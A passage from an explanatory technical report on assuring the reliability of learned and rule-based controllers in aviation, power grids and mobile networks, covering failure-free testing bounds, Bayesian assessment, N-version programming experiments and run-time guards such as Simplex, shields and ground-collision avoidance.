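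The frequency controller's proof has similar weak points. It assumes that power lines lose no energy, that voltages stay constant, and that each battery measures the frequency correctly. Many solar inverters measured it incorrectly during the 2016 California wildfire. Grid planners would also struggle to write better equations for inverters whose code they cannot read.

Engineers can allow for some errors by proving safety for a range of plants instead of one. Julian and Kochenderfer included pilot delay and sensor error in their analysis, and widened the permitted accelerations and turn rates until the proof failed. Engineers can use flight tests to check whether pilots and aircraft stay within the widest bounds for which the proof held.

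## What testing and field experience can show about reliability

Engineers can estimate a controller's reliability by running it on real equipment and counting its failures. They need enough hours of operation, but not the equations for the aircraft or the grid that a proof about a control loop depends on.

### The failure-free testing bound

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident, engineers find the rate at which such a run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

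e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours of operation without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 hours, they need 30,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 base stations together accumulate in 30 hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 hours of operation.

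Showing that a controller meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Even a large fleet would not provide enough evidence. If 5,000 airliners each flew 60,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be one in 100 million hours, ten times the target. The last of that evidence would arrive as the aircraft retired.

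The bound also assumes that the software stays the same, that someone notices every failure, and that the test conditions match those in service. A 30-hour test at 1,000 base stations is weak evidence on the last point. If it falls on a mild spring weekend, it includes no winter storm or New Year's Eve traffic. For failures that depend on such shared conditions, the 30,000 station-hours amount to only 30 hours of observation.

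### Extrapolation and simulation

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined several ways to avoid such long tests. One is a reliability growth model, in which developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

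Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

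Butler and Finelli allowed one theoretical exception, for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 36 billion decisions in 3 billion hours. If 1,000 computers each simulated ten decisions a second, they would get through all of them in six weeks. Flight control software acts ten or more times a second, so it gains far less from faster simulation.

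Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is correct and detects every wrong answer. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulator leaves out a condition that causes failures, more runs will not justify claiming that the chance of failure is one in a billion. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm, designed to capture space debris, that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

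### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Testing is rarely the only evidence of reliability. Engineers may also have reviewed the code or proved some of its properties. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. Before the test, an assessor uses the other evidence to state a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and then updates it with the results.

What an assessor can conclude from failure-free operation depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a controller's reliability and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the same assessor should put the chance of 9,000 more at one in ten.

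A complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, is hard to justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains a method that needs only a partial prior. The assessor considers every prior that fits the evidence and reports the least favourable result.

For example, suppose reviewers can justify 90 per cent confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault, and nothing more. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent sits at a failure rate just above the claimed limit b, where a bad program is most likely to pass the test. After n hours without a failure, confidence in the claim is

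0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 e^(−bn))

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, 10,000 hours without a failure raise the confidence to 96 per cent. The reviewers' work has removed the need for two-thirds of the 30,000 hours of testing. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same test leaves confidence at 90 per cent, nearly all of it from the review.

This formula treats the hours as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that when the earlier evidence is weak, more successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. This is because a very long run of successes may mean that the tests are so alike that one success almost guarantees the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, gives a case in which the cautious answer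 is close to the one that assumes independence. Assessors can reduce the risk by gathering good evidence before they start testing.

### Fault trees and common causes

Hardware engineers avoid billion-hour tests by testing the parts and combining the results. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. To estimate the accident's probability, engineers add the probabilities of two rare failures if either alone could cause it, and multiply them if both must happen and the failures are independent.

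For example, two relays protect a power line, and either can trip the breaker. Each fails to respond to one fault in 1,000. They share a battery that is dead one time in 10,000. The probability that neither relay trips the breaker is about

10⁻⁴ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

The battery accounts for 99 per cent of the risk. Its failure is a common cause, meaning a single failure that disables both relays. A second battery would reduce the risk far more than a third relay.

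If both relays used the same learned model to recognise faults, they would make the same mistakes, like an aircraft's duplicate computers. If that model missed one fault in 1,000, the probability that both fail would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻³.

The tree also contains only the failures someone has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers often derive such models from the design, so omissions in the specification carry over into the model. A battery has a few well-documented ways to fail, but a network fails by giving wrong outputs for some inputs, and engineers usually have no list of those inputs.

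### Whether separate programs fail independently

Separate teams could write different programs for the two relays. This is called design diversity, or N-version programming when several versions run side by side and vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed.

With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence the hourly rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

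In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

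The programmers had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults, which weakens the objection that students are not professionals. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one program and do not claim that voting is useless.

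Programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each program independently gets a tenth of those wrong, and all programs handle the easy inputs correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

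AI coding tools have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) breaks the count down by language and finds 424 to 426 such cases within each. At least 416 of the 429 cases therefore made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages, so changing the language gave almost no protection against shared errors.

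Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had none. By the 3/n rule, a group with no failures in a million cases supports a claim of at most about three failures per million inputs, which is far from one in a billion. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification might prevent shared failures that adding programmers would not.

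Experiments cannot show that software versions fail independently to the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If the team then assumed independence, it would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

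### What changes with a learned controller

The 3/n rule, like the test-data bound in learning assurance, limits only the average failure rate, and errors can be concentrated in particular conditions. If a million test landings include ten banked landings on a flooded runway, and all ten succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate for that kind of landing is 26 per cent. Errors in rule-based controllers also cluster, as at Warsaw, but an engineer can read the triggering condition in the rules.

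The average also changes under distribution shift, when the inputs in service no longer match those in training or testing. Suppose a grid controller makes one bad decision in a million in ordinary weather and one in 1,000 in extreme heat. If heat accounts for 0.1 per cent of decisions, the overall rate is two in a million. If a hotter climate raises that share to 5 per cent, the rate rises to 51 in a million without any change to the software. Testers can recalculate the rate if they have measured performance in extreme heat separately, but they cannot do this for a condition that never occurred in the tests.

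A controller can itself cause operating conditions to differ from the test data. Recordings from a grid contain the states that arose under the old controller. A learned replacement that runs lines closer to their limits will produce states that are rare in those recordings, so good results on recorded data may not carry over to live operation.

Copying one model to many sites makes a failure more serious. Suppose 100 batteries of 20 megawatts each run the same model. If they failed independently, the grid would usually lose 20 megawatts at a time, which the N-1 rule covers, but it would lose 2,000 megawatts at once if the model responded wrongly to a disturbance that reached all of them. Shared rule-based software has the same weakness, as the failures of AT&T's 114 switches and California's solar inverters showed. Operators could limit the loss by running different controllers at different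 sites, though two neural networks trained on the same examples may fail in the same situations.

Retraining a controller restarts the count of operating hours. If an operator installs a new version every month, 1,000 sites accumulate about 720,000 hours on each version before the next replaces it. Even with no failures, the operator cannot show that any version fails less often than about once in 240,000 hours. The operator could count the earlier versions' hours only by showing that the new one behaves the same way.

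A good record of past updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a development method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior opinion about the method. After ten good versions, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. A backward search took under a minute to find ACAS Xu collisions that random simulation seldom found, but the search needed exact equations and a controller with few inputs. Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and applied it to ACAS X prototypes.

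The method uses reinforcement learning against the system under test. A search program chooses the disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors, pilot delays and the other aircraft's manoeuvres. It tries to maximise

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where pₜ is the probability of the disturbance at step t. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty, which grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The program therefore learns to cause collisions, and among those it prefers the likeliest. For example, if a pilot delay with a probability of one in 1,000 causes a collision, and so do three sensor errors with a probability of one in 20 each, the program prefers the delay, because the three errors together have a probability of only one in 8,000.

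A search for failures can give engineers a specific sequence of events to study and fix, whether the controller is learned or rule-based. It does not give them a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some. To estimate the rate, engineers can use importance sampling. For example, they might simulate flooded runways 1,000 times as often as they occur and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. This takes far fewer runs than simulating floods at their real frequency, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well engineers know that frequency.

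### Statistical certificates

Some researchers want regulators to accept a statistical test of a trained network as evidence of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then measures the network's failure rate against that limit, without needing access to its weights. This division is sensible because developers otherwise tend to choose the acceptable risk as well as measure it.

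The measurement uses a tool called RoMA, which works as follows:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and create many slightly altered copies.
2. Record the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforming them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause an error.

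A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1 per cent of an exact count in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but report no measured result for it. Several assumptions become hard to defend at that level. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, while most of a few thousand samples fall near the middle. If one alteration in a million falls in a narrow region where the network fails, 10,000 samples have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The curve could then indicate 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a region could produce a false certificate.

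The margin for sampling error is also impractically demanding. Their formula, Hoeffding's inequality, is the one behind the test-data bound in the section on learning assurance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, it requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At a million samples a second, that would take 73,000 years. A test that allows no failures needs 4.6 billion samples, which would take about 77 minutes, but its result applies only to the conditions sampled.

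The procedure starts from pictures the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses even in unaltered pictures. It also measures errors per picture, but the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and developers would have to work out how many errors in a row make the brakes fail.

These problems are much smaller for modest limits. A margin of one in 1,000 needs 2.3 million samples, which is practical for many networks. Levy and Perl require developers to repeat the test after every update, which they can do because it is automatic. Levy and Perl also accept that the certificate no longer applies if conditions in service move outside the tested range.

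### Whether learned controllers face a double standard

Developers of learned controllers can object that testing never showed that rule-based flight software met the one-in-a-billion target either. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They paraphrased the standard as one that requires a very low failure probability, acknowledges that nobody can prove it, and adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature.

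The objection is correct about testing, but rule-based software usually has stronger evidence of other kinds. Reviewers who have read, traced and proved a short spoiler rule might justify 90 per cent confidence that it contains no faults. They cannot justify that confidence for a network that gets some test examples wrong, so they have to rely mostly on the 3/n rule. A network that a verifier has shown to match its specification everywhere deserves the same confidence as proven code.

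The evidence for rule-based methods is also thinner than it should be. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its highest integrity level, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

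The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a general ceiling of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini say they never set one. A claim of one failure in 100,000 hours needs 300,000 failure-free hours. A thousand sites can log those in less than two weeks, though an operator should spread them over a year to include every season. That level of reliability may be enough for a function that saves energy at base stations. For functions that need much higher reliability, Littlewood and Strigini see three choices: keep the system out of service, use it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement at first and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

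## Guarding a learned controller while it runs

If engineers cannot show that a learned controller is reliable enough, they may still be able to use it with a guard, a second program that can overrule the controller before it does harm. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats guards as a complement to testing and proof, because neither can cover everything a controller will encounter in service.

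### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has four parts:

- The untrusted controller runs the system most of the time. It can be a neural network or any other program that engineers cannot fully verify.
- The trusted fallback is a simpler controller that keeps the system safe, usually at a higher cost or with worse performance.
- The monitor watches the state of the system, and sometimes also the command that the untrusted controller is about to give.
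- The switching rule determines when the monitor hands control to the fallback and when it hands control back.

Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback controller before use but leave the other controller uncertified, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. The hard part is the switching rule, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022).

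The rule has to leave the fallback enough time to work. Suppose the flow on a power line must not exceed 100 per cent of the line's rating and can rise by 1 percentage point a minute. The monitor needs 1 minute to detect the problem, and the fallback needs 5 minutes to stop the rise by cutting a power plant's output.

| Minute | Loading | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | The loading reaches the threshold |
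| 1 | 95% | The monitor detects this and switches to the fallback |
| 6 | 100% | The fallback stops the rise |

In general, the threshold is

limit − rate of rise × (detection time + fallback time) = 100 − 1 × (1 + 5) = 94

Engineers would subtract a further margin for measurement errors, and they also have to use the fastest rise that could occur. At 3 points a minute, the threshold falls to 82 per cent. If the line normally runs at 85 per cent, the fallback would control the line nearly all the time, and the learned controller would be of little use. A faster fallback solves this. If it needed 1 minute instead of 5, the threshold would return to 94 per cent even with the faster rise.

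*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a more general version of the rule. Engineers find the recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, and shrink that set by the furthest the system can move in one time step. The monitor switches to the fallback whenever the system leaves the smaller set. A monitor that checked only whether the system was within its limits would act too late, because the fallback could already be unable to keep the system safe.

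Engineers can compute in advance which states the fallback can recover from, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it would succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the first method leaves less to compute during operation but becomes impractical for complicated systems. The second needs only one simulated recovery at a time, but its predictions become less accurate further ahead.

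How far ahead a monitor must look also depends on how often it checks and how long each check takes. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) derive a rule for this for monitors that check a learned barrier function during operation. For example, a monitor that checks once a minute and takes up to a minute per check must look seven minutes ahead to guarantee five minutes' warning.

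The rule for handing control back needs a gap, like the thermostat's. If the learned controller took over again as soon as the loading fell below 94 per cent, it might push the loading back up, and control would switch back and forth every few minutes, which engineers call chattering. If the fallback keeps control until the loading falls to 88 per cent, and the loading then rises by 1 point a minute, the learned controller has at least six minutes before the next switch.

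### Filters and shields

A Simplex guard replaces the whole controller, even if only one command was slightly too large. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible instead. It solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose u to minimise |u − u*|, provided that the system stays in a recoverable state

where u* is the command the learned controller asked for. For example, a line rated at 600 megawatts (MW) carries 552 MW, and 40 per cent of any extra output from a nearby plant flows over it. The learned controller asks the plant for 50 MW more, which would add 20 MW to the line and take it past the 94 per cent threshold of 564 MW. The filter allows 30 MW, which adds exactly 12.

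A shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options before it chooses one. Engineers write a requirement in a formal logic, and a program works out which actions in each state could lead to a violation. Shields suit controllers with a few distinct actions, such as turning an antenna up or down, while filters suit commands that can take any value in a range.

Each kind of guard has drawbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that filters must solve an optimisation problem during operation and can cause chattering. A Simplex guard restricts the learned controller to the states from which engineers have certified the fallback, and this certified set may be much smaller than the full set of safe states. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the certified set by letting the guard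 choose among several fallbacks.

### Ground-collision avoidance

The best-known guard in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from their pilots' mistakes. In May 2016, an F-16 student over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

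In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller and an autopilot is the fallback. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the autopilot pulls up only at the last moment, at five times the force of gravity.

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots descends about 480 feet a second. If it needs 1.5 seconds to roll level, it falls about 700 feet before it starts to pull up. It then loses another 1,000 feet or so as it pulls up along a curve with a radius of about 3,500 feet. By this rough calculation, the autopilot must take over before the jet drops below 1,700 to 1,800 feet above the ground.

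The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot verify its sensor data, because a false reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground.

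Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and says more than 600 F-16s have it. This is strong evidence that a guard can work in service, but weaker evidence about guarding learned controllers, because pilots rarely put an aircraft on course to hit the ground, while a faulty network might do so often or in unusual ways.

### A standard for guards on aircraft

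*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, applies the same design to functions not developed to standards such as DO-178C. It is intended mainly for drones and uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example.

F3269 extends the Simplex design with an input manager that checks data before the guard uses them. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with one another. F3269 also separates the outer limit, which the aircraft must never cross, from the inner limit, which triggers the fallback. In the power-line example, the outer limit is 100 per cent and the inner limit is 94 per cent.

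The guard protects the aircraft only where both the monitor and the fallback work. F3269 writes this as

coverage = (states where some monitor works) ∩ (states where some fallback works)

If a drone's monitor needs satellite navigation and its fallback is to land in an open field, the guard protects the drone only when it has a good signal and a field within reach. Designers must work out these limits and keep the drone within them. They must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and build the guard to the assurance level that the hazard requires. If a function's failure would be catastrophic, its guard needs the most demanding level, even if the function itself is not certified.

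### Safety nets for collision avoidance

For the compressed collision-avoidance networks, engineers can build a guard that knows in advance where the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this idea at the German Aerospace Center on the two simplified systems for which Julian and Kochenderfer had proved closed-loop safety. A safety net works as follows:

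1. Run the trained network at every grid point of the original table.
2. Wherever its advice differs from the table's, store the correct advice in a list of exceptions.
3. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer.

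| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Networks and exceptions together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of correct advice, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

(One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.) Christensen and colleagues compare the safety nets' sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full table for ACAS X would need. That comparison overstates the savings, because the full table covers many more situations. As the last row shows, a plain list of the correct advice at the same grid points would take less memory than either safety net as built, and would need no neural network. They estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB,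 well below the 34.8 MiB of its plain list. The horizontal safety net would still take more memory than its plain list, because its networks alone need 3.22 MiB. It is unclear how the two methods would compare at full scale, where a single network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states.

A safety net strengthens the argument for certification. EASA asks for generalisation bounds, but these are usually too loose to be useful for neural networks. With a safety net, the error at the grid points is zero because the developers have checked them all. Between the points, the guarantee depends on rounding, whereas the original tables interpolate. An earlier study of safety nets proved agreement across whole regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds. Neither method shows that the tables' advice is safe.

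### A shield for mobile antennas

Ericsson researchers have built a shield for a controller that tilts the antennas on mobile base stations. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves customers at the edge without coverage. At each step, the learned controller can tilt an antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, describe how the shield decides which of these to block:

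1. An engineer writes a requirement in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually".
2. A program turns the requirement into an automaton, a diagram that tracks whether a sequence of events has met the requirement.
3. From the controller's training records, the program estimates how likely each action is to lead from one network state to another.
4. It combines the two and searches for sequences that violate the requirement.
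5. The shield blocks any action with a 10 per cent chance of starting such a sequence.

Nikou and colleagues tested a shielded controller on a simulated city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. For one requirement, the share of safe states rose from 76 to 81.6 per cent. They also report that the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The controller's total reward rose by 68 per cent. Removing options from a well-trained controller should not improve its score, so the unshielded controller was probably far from the best possible.

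More than 18 per cent of states were still unsafe with the shield on, partly because of the 10 per cent rule. If a controller takes ten actions, each with an independent 9 per cent risk of a violation, the shield allows them all, but the chance of at least one violation is 61 per cent. The shield also depends on a simplified model that leaves out some measurements, and Nikou and colleagues have not yet assessed how much this reduces accuracy.

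One of their example requirements is wrong as printed. It is meant to say that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal does not reach too far into other cells, but the formula uses the symbol for "eventually" where it needs "always". A shield built from this formula would allow an antenna to overshoot all day as long as it stopped once.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), from another Ericsson team, describes a shield that does not use formal logic. The shield continually compares the learned controller's performance with that of safe baseline controllers before it allows a change of tilt.

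### Learning to run a power network

The French grid operator RTE set up the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, held every year from 2019 to 2023, to encourage research on learned grid control. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes how entrants submit agents that operate a simulated grid over several days in five-minute steps. The agents control the grid mainly by rearranging the connections inside a substation, which sends power along different lines.

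If an agent leaves a line overloaded, the simulator can disconnect it and recompute the flows. In an example from *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), the loss of one line overloads three more and the whole grid blacks out. The agent loses if any customer or generator is cut off. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent can by default change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. It therefore cannot quickly undo a bad action.

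Successful agents add two simple rules around the learned part. One is an activation threshold, under which the agent does nothing unless a line's loading exceeds a set level. An entry in the first contest introduced this rule, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports that all later solutions adopted it.

The other rule is to simulate an action before taking it. Suppose the most heavily loaded line is at 97 per cent, and the neural network proposes three actions. A power-flow simulation predicts that they would bring the highest line loading to 88, 99 and 104 per cent respectively, so the agent takes the first. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes how the best agent in a 2021 contest used a neural network to search sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the most promising ones. The runner-up had no such network and used rules and simulation to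 choose from a list of actions that an earlier learned agent had found effective.

The activation threshold gives the learned agent control when danger approaches, which is when a Simplex guard would take it away. This prevents needless actions on a healthy grid, but it means the agent acts when there is least room for error. The safeguard is the simulation, which depends on the accuracy of the grid model and forecasts. If every simulated action makes matters worse, the agent has no trusted fallback, and in a real control room an operator would have to find another solution.

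### How guards fail

A guard needs a safe state to return to. A car can stop and an aeroplane can circle, but an overloaded grid may have no safe option except to disconnect customers. Ericsson's shield has the same problem when every action could violate the requirement. The researchers then relax the requirement by trial and error until some actions become acceptable. This keeps the antenna working, but the guarantee no longer holds in the most difficult situations.

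A monitor can also miss the hazard. One that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS on the 737 MAX would have detected nothing wrong. Auto GCAS cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from its terrain map. A threshold can also fail when conditions change suddenly. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, line B jumps from 60 to 100 per cent of its rating the moment line A trips, so a threshold of 94 per cent would give no warning. The monitor would have to run a contingency analysis as well as measure the loading.

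Making a monitor more sensitive leads to false alarms. The FAA sponsored a test of a ground-collision guard for light aircraft, which cannot climb as steeply as fighters. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations and found that the guard protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of them. They then replayed more than 8,000 recorded flights and found that it would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports. Errors in the recorded positions and ground heights caused some of these activations, so the rate on a real aircraft might be lower. It would still need to be much lower, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering.

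Two guards can give conflicting commands, such as a climb from a ground-collision guard and a descent from a mid-air-collision guard. F3269 requires a rule for choosing between monitors within one system, and it covers separate guards only if they control different outputs. That condition is too weak for a power grid, because two remedial action schemes can control different generators but affect the same lines, and together cut twice as much power as necessary.

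A fallback that rarely runs may not work when the guard switches to it. After ten successful rescues and no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 26 per cent. Flight testing can lower this limit. Slides by the US Air Force and NASA from 2009 report more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight during development. If none of them failed, the limit is about one failure in 830. Operators can also test the fallback at quiet times, as they test relays, to check for faults such as a dead battery or an outdated setting.

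### Whether only the guard needs full verification

Supporters of run-time assurance claim that engineers can leave the learned controller unverified. The logic is sound, because if the guard lets a command through only when the fallback could still recover afterwards, the system stays recoverable whatever the learned controller does. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the controller changes. This would save a lot of effort for operators who retrain every month, and F3269 is meant to let developers update the guarded function with little new approval work.

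*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) leaves the fallback unverified too. Before each command, the monitor has the fallback produce a complete plan to reach lasting safety from the state that the command would lead to. If the plan passes a check, the monitor allows the command and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the last plan that passed. In a case study, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers have to trust only the checking program, the hardware and the model of how the aircraft moves.

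The claim depends on the guard never failing. Suppose a learned controller needs the guard to intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails one time in 10,000 when needed. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To reach one accident in a billion hours, engineers must either improve the guard so that it fails only one time in a million or show that the controller needs it only once in 100,000 hours.

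This still makes the task much easier. Showing that a controller needs rescuing at most once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a rescue, instead of the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to test for the final target directly. But the calculation fails if the same storm or faulty sensor disables both the controller and the guard.

Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarded controller must still merit some confidence of its own, and F3269 includes a warning against using a guard to make up for poor design. A retrained controller may trigger the guard more often, or in situations where the fallback has never run. An operator who relies on a guard to avoid verifying each new version should therefore at least measure in simulation how often, and in which states, that version triggers the guard before deploying it.

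## Turning a learned policy into something engineers can read

A guard can block a bad command, but it doesn't show engineers why the controller gave it or what the controller will do next. They need a readable account of the policy for that. They can explain its decisions one at a time, train a simpler model to imitate it, or deploy readable rules or code from the start.

### Explaining single decisions

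SHAP, a feature attribution method, calculates how much each input contributed to the output. It starts from a reference input, switches each value to its actual level one at a time, and measures how much each switch changes the output. Each input's contribution is the average of its changes over every possible order of switching.

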